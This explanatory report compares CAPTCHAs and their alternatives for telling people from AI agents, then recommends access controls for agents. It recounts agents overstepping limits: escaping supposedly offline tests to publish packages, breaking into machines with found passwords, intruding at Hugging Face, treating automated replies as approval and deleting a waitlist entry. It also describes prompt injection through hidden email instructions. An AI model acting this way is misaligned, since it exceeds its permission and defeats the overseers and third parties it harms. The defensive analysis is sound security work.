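Website operators who put a CAPTCHA on a form usually want to know whether the visitor is a person, whether each person has only one account, whether somebody has authorised the visitor if it is an agent, and whether the visitor is abusing the site. One puzzle used to be a tolerable test for all four, because programs that could open accounts in bulk couldn't read distorted text, and people rarely opened accounts in bulk by hand.

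Confirming that a visitor is a person is no longer a reliable way to tell whether the visitor has a single account, is authorised or is harmless. If a woman sends her agent to buy one concert ticket, a site that checks only for a person will turn it away, even though she has a single account, authorised the purchase and harms nobody. The same site will also serve fifty people whom a tout has paid to buy tickets by hand.

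Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, argues that sites should check whether a visitor is trustworthy rather than human, according to @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか?* (2026). The company has an interest in this view, since its customers' agents are not human. Trust is also too vague a standard, because sites need different evidence to assess the number of accounts, the agent's authority and the harm it does.

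### What a puzzle costs an attacker

A CAPTCHA can make attacks more expensive even if some programs pass it. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker c and independently succeeds with probability p. The attacker needs 1/p attempts per success on average, so each success costs c/p on average. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose an agent has a 0.24 chance of passing on each attempt, close to what Claude Opus 4.6 scored when Song and colleagues judged its actions as well as its answers. The agent then needs about 4.2 attempts per success on average, and its chance of passing at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75 percent.

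Limiting attempts lowers an agent's chance of passing at least once, but it also affects people. The table shows this chance as a percentage. It includes the 81 percent success rate that Searles and colleagues measured for people on reCAPTCHA photo grids, and results from *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for agents.

| Visitor | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
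|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with p = 0.24 | 24 | 56 | 75 |
| People on reCAPTCHA photo grids | 81 | 99.3 | over 99.9 |
| Best agent on *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* | 5.9 | 17 | 26 |
| People on *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* | 98.8 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

A site that allowed one attempt at a photo grid would stop the agent three times out of four, but would also turn away nearly one person in five. With three attempts, it would turn away fewer than one person in a hundred, but the agent would get in more than half the time. The three-attempt figures assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the agent's figure is probably too high.

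The newer puzzles offer a much better tradeoff, though perhaps not for long. The best agent in that benchmark used GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. It also ran in Browser Use, which may have lowered its score. A new design may protect a site only until somebody trains a model on solved examples of it, as Zhang and colleagues did with older designs.

A limit on attempts also works only if the attacker can't easily start again as somebody new. If a fresh identity, such as a network address or an email account, costs f and allows k attempts, each success costs

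c/p + f / (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.24, an attacker needs an average of 1.3 identities per success when each identity gets five attempts, and 4.2 when each gets one. The stricter limit triples what the attacker spends on identities, but that spending is still close to zero because residential proxies make network addresses very cheap. Most alternatives to puzzles are attempts to find an identity that is expensive for an attacker but free for an ordinary visitor.

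### The price of human solvers

Even if models do badly on a puzzle, attackers can pay people to solve it, which limits how much the puzzle can cost them. If ordinary visitors pass 98.8 percent of the time, workers at a CAPTCHA farm will do about as well.

Human CAPTCHA-solving services have kept their prices low for more than a decade. Krebs on Security (2012) quoted a service that charged $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs and drew most of its workers from China, India, Pakistan and Vietnam. F5's *I Was a Human CAPTCHA Solver* reports that another service, 2Captcha, charged $0.75 per thousand for traditional CAPTCHAs and $2.99 for reCAPTCHAs. Ousat and colleagues list 2Captcha at $1.45 to $2.99 in 2026.

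Harder puzzles raise the price of getting past a CAPTCHA only a little. 2Captcha passed 58 percent of hCaptcha's harder puzzles, so if a buyer paid $2.99 per thousand attempts, including failures, each thousand successes would cost $5.16. The other service that handled hCaptcha passed every time and charged no more than $2.10 per thousand.

If human solvers charge $2.99 per thousand solved CAPTCHAs, an agent that succeeds on 24% of attempts is cheaper only if it costs less than $0.72 per thousand attempts. United Nations University says that cloud-hosted vision models cost more than human solvers at scale, whereas a free model on the attacker's own laptop costs only electricity. Attackers can choose the cheapest option, so a common puzzle adds at most about a third of a cent to the cost of each success.

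Whether that matters depends on what the attacker gains. Suppose a spammer posts a million comments, and one in 100,000 leads to a sale worth $50. The spammer earns $500 but pays $750 for solving at F5's lowest price, so the puzzle makes the campaign unprofitable. Paying a third of a cent won't deter someone who wants a single account from which to publish malware.

The calculation also depends on someone weighing the cost. An agent that meets a puzzle during a task may keep trying, as Claude Mythos 5 did at PyPI, while whoever runs it pays the bill.

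### Behavioural scores

Invisible checks such as reCAPTCHA v3 shift an attacker's costs from individual attempts to a convincing history. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, agents needed a long-used Google account to pass, which an attacker would have to build up or acquire but could then reuse. If such an account costs $20 and lasts for 1,000 sign-ups, it adds two cents to the cost of each, but if Google stops trusting it after ten, it adds two dollars. One account lasted for hundreds of logins in the tests, but all of them were on the researchers' own sites, so it might not last as long in an attack on thousands of strangers' sites.

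A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the agents scored as high as genuine users. Ousat and colleagues instead recommend tying the verdict to a device or account that the attacker can't move to another machine. They also advise sites to treat a completed challenge as weak evidence that the visitor is human.

The main objection to behavioural scoring is that it requires surveillance. United Nations University says reCAPTCHA collects browsing history, mouse movements, login state, and details of the visitor's fonts and graphics card. It also reports that the French data protection authority found the service used "excessive personal data for purposes other than security". In April 2026, Google became a data processor for reCAPTCHA, which under European law means it handles the data on the website's behalf. This changes who is responsible for the data but doesn't by itself reduce how much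 reCAPTCHA collects.

Visitors who block scripts give the provider nothing to score. A site that treats a missing score as a low one will turn these people away for protecting their privacy. It could instead offer them a simple image puzzle that works without scripts. Attackers can block scripts too, so the site would have to restrict what visitors can do after solving the puzzle, for example by holding their first post for a moderator.

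Some services instead require the browser to complete a short calculation, a method called proof of work. This needs no record of the visitor's behaviour, but it usually needs a script. It would barely slow an attacker with fast hardware, and United Nations University points out that it burdens low-powered phones more than other machines.

As of late 2026, behavioural scoring is the most common of the alternatives. Google now offers reCAPTCHA as part of a larger product, Google Cloud Fraud Defense. According to United Nations University, Google has cut the free allowance from a million checks a month to 10,000, which gives smaller sites a reason to consider other services.

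### Agents that sign their requests

Agents that identify themselves would spare websites some of this guesswork. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a way to do this, known as Web Bot Auth. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, are developing the protocol within the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

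Suppose a travel company's agent looks up prices on a hotel's website.

1. The travel company creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a fixed address on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short text. The text includes the hotel's domain name, the address of the public key, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire. The agent sends the signature with the request.
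3. The hotel's server fetches the public key, or uses a copy it has saved, and checks that the signature matches and hasn't expired.
4. The hotel then applies its own rules for that travel company, such as letting the request through, limiting how many it accepts per minute, or blocking it.

A valid signature proves that somebody with the travel company's private key signed the message. It doesn't prove that the company is honest, that the agent is harmless, or that any customer asked for the search. Meunier and Major leave authenticating human users and delegating authority outside the protocol.

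The signature may also cover less than a site owner expects. In its simplest form, it covers the hotel's domain but not the page or the content of the request, so anyone who obtains a copy of the signature can attach it to other requests to the same hotel until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, and the blog post *web-bot-auth* says that Cloudflare recommends about one minute. If a thief gets the private key, the travel company can remove the matching public key from its website, but servers that have saved a copy of the public key will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh that copy.

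Criminals won't sign their requests, as Meunier and Major accept. They say the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. It still prevents other programs from posing as the travel company's agent, which is easy today because any program can claim any name. A site can then let known agents in without a puzzle. It shouldn't trust an unfamiliar signature, because an operator with a bad reputation can buy a new domain. It also shouldn't treat unsigned requests as suspicious, because nearly all human visitors send them.

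Honest operators also need a reason to sign their agents. hCaptcha says legitimate agents should identify themselves, and it gives its customers tools to block, challenge or restrict agents. If sites block signed agents while disguised ones get in, operators will have good reason to stop signing. Excusing signed agents from puzzles would encourage operators to keep signing.

Cloudflare already checks Web Bot Auth signatures, although the protocol is not yet a standard. Meunier and Major published the current working draft on September 1, 2026. According to *web-bot-auth*, the working group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which an operator states an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. A site has to take the stated purpose on trust, but it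 can compare the stated rate with its own logs.

### Anonymous tokens

A signature lets websites recognise an agent's operator, but many human visitors do not want to be recognised. Anonymous token systems, the best known of which is Privacy Pass, let a visitor prove to a website that they passed a check elsewhere without revealing who they are.

The visitor first satisfies an issuer, for example by solving one puzzle or using a device that the manufacturer can confirm is genuine. The issuer then signs a token without seeing it. In a simplified version of one method, the visitor picks a random token m and a random number r, and sends the issuer m·rᵉ, which hides m. Here e is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer raises this value to the power of its private key d, which gives mᵈ·r. The visitor divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m. All the arithmetic is modulo a very large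 number.

The visitor later presents m and its signature to a website in place of a puzzle. The website checks the signature and confirms that nobody has used the token before. Even if the website and the issuer compare records, they can't tell which visitor received that token.

Apple's Private Access Tokens confirm that a request comes from a genuine, unmodified device. United Nations University says that Cloudflare already uses them to spare Safari users from CAPTCHAs. A token doesn't show that a person is present, since an agent running on its owner's Mac can use one too. But an attacker who wants many tokens needs many Apple devices or a way to get more tokens from each one, and the issuer can limit how many it signs per device.

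United Nations University objects that such systems exclude Linux users, older devices and custom-built machines, and could let Apple and Google decide who gets easy access to the web. A site can avoid this by making tokens optional and keeping another way in, but attackers will then use that instead. Optional tokens therefore make access easier for honest visitors without making attacks harder. Requiring tokens does make attacks harder, but it shuts out people whose devices don't support them.

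The IETF published the core Privacy Pass specifications in 2024, so this method is further along as a standard than Web Bot Auth. In late 2026, its usefulness to a site still depends on how many visitors have a supported device and browser.

### Personhood credentials and identity checks

None of these methods shows that two accounts belong to different people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential for this purpose. An issuer, such as a tax office, would give each person at most one credential, which they could use on many websites without revealing their identity.

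To enrol, a person shows the issuer evidence that requires contact with the offline world, such as a passport. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential, then sends one to their phone. When a forum later requires proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential nobody has yet used at this forum. Such a proof demonstrates mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The forum receives only a pseudonym, and other sites receive different ones. Neither the sites nor the issuer can connect the pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

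Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which rely on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. Suppose a forum accepts credentials from three issuers, each of which gives a person only one, and allows one account per credential. A person could then open at most three accounts with their own credentials, so someone the forum bans could come back at most twice.

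The credential doesn't show who is using an account, so its holder can open one and then hand it to an agent. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a site lets people use one credential without limit. At a site with limits, such farms would have much less to sell than CAPTCHA farms, because one worker can solve thousands of puzzles for a client but supply only one account per issuer. At an assumed rent of $5 each, 10,000 accounts would cost $50,000, compared with about $30 for 10,000 solved reCAPTCHAs. But an attacker who needs only one account could rent a single credential or use their own.

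The strongest objections concern exclusion and power. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identification, and note that refugees in particular may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. A hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create fake people. Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers, auditing them, and keeping the credential optional for basic services. These measures help, and each extra issuer gives people another option if one treats them unfairly, but it also lets everyone open another account.

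Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for their agents. A site would learn that a real person was behind an agent, but not who, and could suspend that person's credential if the agent caused trouble. If the agent also signed its requests with Web Bot Auth, the site would know which operator's key it used. The site still wouldn't know whether the person had approved a particular purchase.

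Ordinary identity checks require much more information, such as a photo of an identity document and a matching selfie. They suit a bank that must know its customers' names, but a forum that only wants to limit accounts would be collecting sensitive documents it doesn't need. The checks are also becoming less reliable. Adler and colleagues report that AI can fake the selfie and that criminals can buy photos of real people holding their passports. Phone numbers and email addresses are less intrusive, but one person can get many of them.

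In 2024, personhood credentials were mostly a proposal, although Adler and colleagues pointed to British Columbia's Person Credential as a closely related system. They also mentioned Worldcoin, a non-governmental system that governments restricted over its data collection, though they later lifted some of the restrictions. None of the four bot-detection services that Ousat and colleagues tallied on popular websites in 2026 requires a personhood credential. A site that adopts one in late 2026 therefore can't assume that its visitors already have it.

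### Who a harder puzzle shuts out

The simplest response to better models is to make puzzles harder, but this shuts out some people first. A visitor with a tremor may never manage a slider with a small handle and a narrow target, like the hard one in HLL.

Average pass rates hide this problem. If people pass a photo grid 81 percent of the time, the formula predicts that almost everyone will pass within three attempts. But a blind visitor has no chance of passing, regardless of the number of attempts.

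The usual alternative for blind visitors is an audio CAPTCHA. United Nations University cites a 2010 study in which up to half of users gave up on audio CAPTCHAs. Solving one took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 seconds for a visual puzzle. The study is old, but it is still hard to make an audio CAPTCHA both secure and usable. Ousat and colleagues cite a 2025 study that defeated reCAPTCHA's audio version with ordinary speech recognition software. Attackers can choose the easiest puzzle a site offers, so clear audio lets their programs avoid the visual one. Distorting the audio further shuts out the people who depend on it, who may not be able to do any other puzzle.

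Models also improve with each release, while people's eyesight and motor control stay the same. GPT-5.4 already did about as well as people on CaptchaArena's grids of separate photographs, so it would be hard to make these grids difficult enough to stop the model without also stopping many people.

The number of people CAPTCHAs already shut out is hard to estimate. United Nations University repeats an estimate by GeeTest, a CAPTCHA vendor, that inaccessible designs do not work for at least 15 percent of website users. The World Health Organization puts the share of the world's population with a significant disability at about the same level, 16 percent. Many of those people can solve ordinary puzzles, so GeeTest's estimate is probably too high unless it includes many people without disabilities.

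Banning agents can cause similar harm. A blind person may rely on an agent to read a badly designed page and fill in its form, and a site that blocks every agent removes that help.

### A comment form, an account and a package registry

For a comment form, the most important question is whether the comment is abusive, and it hardly matters whether a person typed it or asked an agent to post it. The site can filter the text, limit how often each visitor posts, and hold a newcomer's first comment if it includes links. It can also add a hidden field that people don't see but simple programs fill in. United Nations University cites a 2011 test in which the share of visitors who completed a sign-up form rose from 48 to 64 percent after its owner replaced the CAPTCHA with hidden fields and timing checks. An agent that reads the page carefully may avoid such traps. If spam continues, a puzzle can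 still help, because each comment earns the spammer so little.

For account registration, the main goal is to stop one person from opening hundreds of accounts. The site can use a behavioural score and a confirmed email address, accept anonymous tokens as a shortcut, and show puzzles only in doubtful cases, allowing about three attempts and offering an accessible alternative. Some attackers will still get in, so new accounts should have low limits on messages and purchases until they have behaved normally for a while. A personhood credential makes sense for features that depend on counting people, such as votes or free trials, as long as people without one can still use the rest of the site. The site also needs a plan for when its verification provider fails. According to United Nations University, reCAPTCHA and Turnstile both went offline for several hours at the same time in 2026, although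 the source for this is hCaptcha, which competes with both.

A package registry has a different problem, because one malicious account can do serious damage. Puzzles and limits on the number of accounts do little against an attacker who needs only one, so the registry has to examine what the account publishes. PyPI's automatic checks removed Claude Mythos 5's package only after outside systems had installed it. A registry could finish such checks before publishing a new account's first package and have a person review doubtful cases. Established projects could publish without waiting, so urgent security fixes aren't delayed. For a new package that nobody depends on yet, a delay of a few hours would do its author little harm.

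## What the evidence implies for access control

Testers told Claude Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Their statement was a false description of the network, not an instruction to stay offline. Even an instruction could only have influenced what the model tried, because text in a prompt can't close a connection.

Clear instructions help, as AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed, but 2 attacks in 500 runs remained when AISI ruled out internet access. At that rate, 100,000 similar runs would include about 400 attacks. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security agencies from five countries warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

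Access controls use software outside the model to allow or block actions, applying the same rules whatever the model has concluded. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

### An account holder that tries everything

Many excess permissions do no harm for years because nobody uses them. An accountant mistakenly given access to the personnel folder may never open it, but an agent searching for a missing figure might open every folder it can.

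Suppose an account holder has a chance q of trying a particular excess permission during any one task. The chance that they have tried it at least once after n tasks is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. After 1,000 tasks, this is below 10 percent for a person who tries it in one task out of 10,000, but above 99.99 percent for an agent that tries it in one task out of 100. These rates are invented, but they show how a fault that was harmless in practice can become dangerous when an agent replaces a person, even if the system stays the same.

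In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. The agencies advise them to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", as quoted in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

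### How the controls work

Each agent should have its own identity. If several agents share an employee's account, no one can tell from the logs which of them deleted a file, and closing the account stops them all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic key and keeping a register of approved agents. When an agent contacts a server, each side proves that it holds its private key, and the server refuses any agent that isn't on the register. This identity is for systems that the company runs and where it can set the agent's permissions, whereas Web Bot Auth signatures identify an agent's operator to third parties.

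The company also has to know which credentials its agents hold. Saul (2026), who leads incident response for Amazon's cloud customers, advises listing every role, key, service account and delegation token before an incident.

Short-lived credentials limit what an agent can do and for how long. The agent proves its identity to a credential service and names its task. The service checks the company's rules and issues a token for certain actions on certain data, with an expiry time. The server checks the token at each request. If it checked only when the agent started, the agent could keep using an approval that the company had since withdrawn. Expiry makes a stolen token less useful, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing a valid one.

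Companies should also keep secrets out of any file an agent can read. When an older system accepts only a permanent password, a separate program can hold the password and add it to the agent's requests after they leave the agent's machine. That program must limit which requests it forwards, or the agent can still do everything the password allows.

A leak at the company OpenCode in October 2026 shows why stored keys are hard to control. OpenCode told users of its hosted service that keys to outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had been exposed. It said 1.4 percent of users were affected, and some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. The Lebanese news site Lebanon24 relays this from an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. BeyondTrust points out that only the provider that issued a key can revoke it, and that the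 account owner who has to request this may not know about the leak.

Blocking outbound connections by default limits an agent to destinations on an approved list. The three US agencies recommend sending this traffic through a monitored gateway. The gateway has to run on equipment the agent can't change, because an agent with administrator rights could switch off a firewall on its own machine. Testers can check the block before each run by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's machine. This check would probably have exposed the open connection in the Mythos 5 case.

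Agents can also get out through an approved destination, as OpenAI's agents did through the package server. The gateway should therefore limit what agents can do there, for example by allowing downloads but not uploads. That would make it harder for agents to leave messages at the destination, but it might not stop them from exploiting a flaw in the server.

Finally, a person should approve actions that cannot be undone. The agent's own account must lack permission to carry them out, because otherwise the agent could act without approval. Instead, the agent sends the proposed action to a separate service, which shows a person exactly what will happen and carries it out only if they agree. GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. With a separate service, that reply would not have given it any new permissions. The Australian Signals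 Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Their examples include resetting systems and deleting critical records.

An AI assistant using an Australian gym's booking system booked classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user had not approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. An approval step would have given the user a chance to refuse. But the user had no right to remove another customer from the list, so the gym's system should have rejected the request even if the user had approved it.

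### The confused deputy

Access controls can also fail when a program uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Security engineers call this the confused-deputy problem.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The employee isn't allowed to delete the logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. In a similar example involving a procurement agent, the records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

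To prevent this, the system should allow only actions that fall within all three of the following sets:

allowed = A ∩ U ∩ T

Here A is what the agent may do, U is what the user may do, and T is what the task requires. The update agent may write to the logs, but the employee may not, so the system refuses the request. This works only if the request includes the employee's identity and software outside the model makes the decision.

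The same applies when agents hand work to one another. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a programming assistant with a powerful token for GitHub, a site where developers store code. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handoff, and an attacker then gets that agent to make a private repository public. If the second agent had received only the user's identity and a new token for its own task, it couldn't have done this.

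Checking the user's rights doesn't help when an attacker manipulates an agent that is working for a privileged user. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When an employee asks an assistant to summarise the thread, the assistant sends the conversation and earlier attachments to the attacker. The employee is allowed to read and send all of this, so U includes both permissions. T should not include permission to send email, because summarising a thread doesn't require it.

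### A backup agent with two different roles

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to back up its client files every night. The firm's administrator could give the agent a narrow role or a broad one, which is quick to set up and unlikely to cause errors.

| What the agent can reach | Broad role | Narrow role |
|---|---|---|
| Files it can read | Every file on every server, including payroll and stored passwords | The client folder |
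| Files it can change | All of them | None |
| Existing backups | Can overwrite or delete them | Cannot change them, only add new ones |
| Other software | Can install programs and turn off malware protection | None |
| Other machines | Can log in to all of them | None |
| Internet | Any address | None, apart from the backup storage |
| Activity logs | Can edit them | Cannot edit them |
| Credential | Permanent administrator password | New token each night, valid for one hour |

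If the backup storage fills up, an agent with the broad role could delete old backups to make room, including the only good copy of a damaged file. It could also find a cloud password in a script and use it to buy more storage. With the narrow role, it can do neither, so it has to report the problem.

The narrow role also reduces the damage from theft. A thief could use the permanent password until somebody changed it, but could use the nightly token for an hour at most. The thief could still read every client file during that hour. The agent could also still make an incomplete backup, so the firm has to test whether it can restore its files.

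The narrow role takes more work. If the firm adds a second client folder, somebody has to add it to the role, or the agent won't back it up. Restoring files overwrites live data, so it requires a different role and is a good place to require a person's approval.

### Which cases these controls would have stopped

The table gives the control most likely to have stopped each of seven cases, and one that would not have been enough.

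| Case | Most useful control | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 at PyPI | A working block on outbound connections | Narrow credentials, because the model opened its own account |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 on a third party's machine | The same block, or no password in a file on that machine | A separate identity, because the model could log in with the password it found |
| OpenAI agent, May | Short-lived user credentials at Hugging Face | A list of approved sites that included Hugging Face |
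| OpenAI agents, July | Narrow service credentials at Hugging Face, to limit the spread | A block on outbound connections, because of an unknown vulnerability |
| Irregular's backup agent | No administrator password in its tools folder | Short-lived credentials for the agent, because it used another account's password |
| GPT-6 Astra reading Slack messages | An account that can't read other services' tokens | Removing secrets from files, because the token was in a running service |
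| OpenAI's practice social media site | A browser without administrator rights | A block on outbound connections, because the agent stayed inside |

A working block on outbound connections would have stopped all four of Anthropic's break-ins. But the testers already believed the models were offline, so these cases are better evidence for testing controls than for adopting them. In AISI's exercise, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, so they would have needed a gateway that held risky actions, such as publishing software, until a person approved them.

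At Hugging Face, narrow credentials might have confined the agents to a few servers, or at least slowed them down. A fast response also matters, and CISA published guidance on containing such intrusions in December 2026 (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

The victims of these attacks had no say in how the developers ran their tests. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains that the official practices leave them exposed. Victims can still limit what their own credentials allow and remove passwords from files, which would also help against human intruders.

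### What official bodies recommend

OWASP, a non-profit community known for its lists of common software risks, published a list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes identity and privilege abuse, misplaced human trust in agents, and rogue agents. OWASP also proposes a principle of "least agency", which the security company Aikido explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. For example, least privilege would limit which invoices an agent can pay, and least agency might also limit how many it can pay before a person checks them.

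The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of those partners, said the same month that if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions, the agent isn't ready for use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In August, after several incidents, the NCSC published interim advice that again called for isolation, human oversight and tightly controlled access, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports.

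The NSA and CISA had already helped write the May guidance when they and NIST issued the October practices, although National Law Review calls the practices the first government effort of this kind. The practices add a definition of a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the operator's limits. This excludes actions that an attacker caused with hidden instructions. According to Lebanon24, BeyondTrust objects that investigators often can't tell the two apart during an incident, though they can see which credentials the agent used. This is a good reason to respond to both kinds of incident in the same way at first and classify them later.

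Later that month, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out NIST's ten principles for agent identity, including temporary and revocable access, human involvement when the stakes are high, and records the agent can't alter. According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

None of this guidance includes measurements of how well it works. The May guidance says that tests of agent security are so immature that reliable validation is nearly impossible. AISI compared instructions rather than permissions, and OpenAI changed software and instructions together in its preliminary test of its product set-up, so the test can't separate their effects.

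Researchers could run the same tasks under a broad role and a narrow one, and count both the bypasses and the tasks completed. Without such a test, the case for these controls rests mainly on how they work. An agent can't use a password that isn't there, but nobody knows how often it would find another way around the restriction.

### Breadth, careless approval and drift

Limiting agents' access will make some useful tasks slower or impossible, and a common objection is that agents need broad access to be useful. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict. A company can start with a narrow role and let the agent request more access for a particular task, with a time limit. It can also let an agent read widely but change little,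 provided the files contain no passwords or sensitive data. Australia's cybersecurity agency similarly recommends increasing autonomy only as confidence grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

Narrow roles also create more barriers, and unrequested bypasses begin when an agent meets a barrier. A narrow role should therefore give the agent an acceptable way to stop. Anthropic's research model reliably took a penalty-free exit once its target had disappeared. That result covers only one model and one kind of failure, but adding such an option takes little effort.

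Another objection is that people approve agents' requests without reading them. Lebanon24 reports that BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands from coding agents in four weeks, arising from about 132,000 user requests, or nearly ten commands per request. Approving every command at five seconds each would take about 1,800 hours, the full working time of 11 people over those four weeks, and nobody would read carefully at that pace. If only one command in 1,000 needed approval, one person could spend a minute on each and finish in about 21 hours.

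Fewer approval requests don't help if the agent's explanation is misleading. Sotiropoulos describes a finance worker who approves a fraudulent payment because an assistant claims to have verified it. The approval service should therefore take the amount and recipient from the payment order, not from the agent's summary. Even then, the worker may not know that the recipient is a fraudster, so large payments need an independent check. For actions that can be undone, a short delay and an undo button may work better than asking for approval.

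A narrow role can also become broad within a year, because people add rights for urgent jobs and forget to remove them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular audits, but audits depend on someone having the time. Expiry dates are more reliable because a permission lapses unless someone renews it. However, they can cause rare but important jobs to fail. An agent that restores files after a disaster may have lost its access months earlier, so the company should test such roles on a schedule and renew their permissions at each test.

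### Using agents to find the faults first

The abilities that let agents exploit a badly configured system can also help its owner find the faults. At the price of Claude Opus 4.7's runs on the Linux test machines, finding one fault on each of 1,000 similar servers would cost about $180. Checking real servers would probably cost more, because an agent may use all its rounds on a machine with no fault. A small model like the one Normann and colleagues trained would be much cheaper and can run on a company's own hardware, so details of the faults can stay inside the company. However, it may do badly on kinds of fault left out of its training.

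Defenders have some advantages. They can give an agent the actual settings, test every role and repeat the search after each change. Hints helped small models a great deal on the Linux machines, and a company's own documentation could serve as a much better hint. But attackers need only one fault that the company has missed, and they can use the same models.

Ordinary software can already find many excess permissions by comparing the permissions an application has with the ones it needs. Agents are more useful for finding faults that span several systems, such as a password in one system's script that opens another. They will also report some faults that don't exist, and staff who have to check hundreds of false reports may fix fewer real faults than if they had looked for them themselves.

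A fault-finding agent has an offensive task, so it needs the same controls as any other offensive agent. It should work on a copy of the system where possible, with outbound connections blocked and test credentials that don't work elsewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in separate advice on defensive agents, recommends logging their actions and having a way to halt them. The agent should report faults to a person instead of fixing them itself, because removing a permission that a live service depends on can bring that service down.
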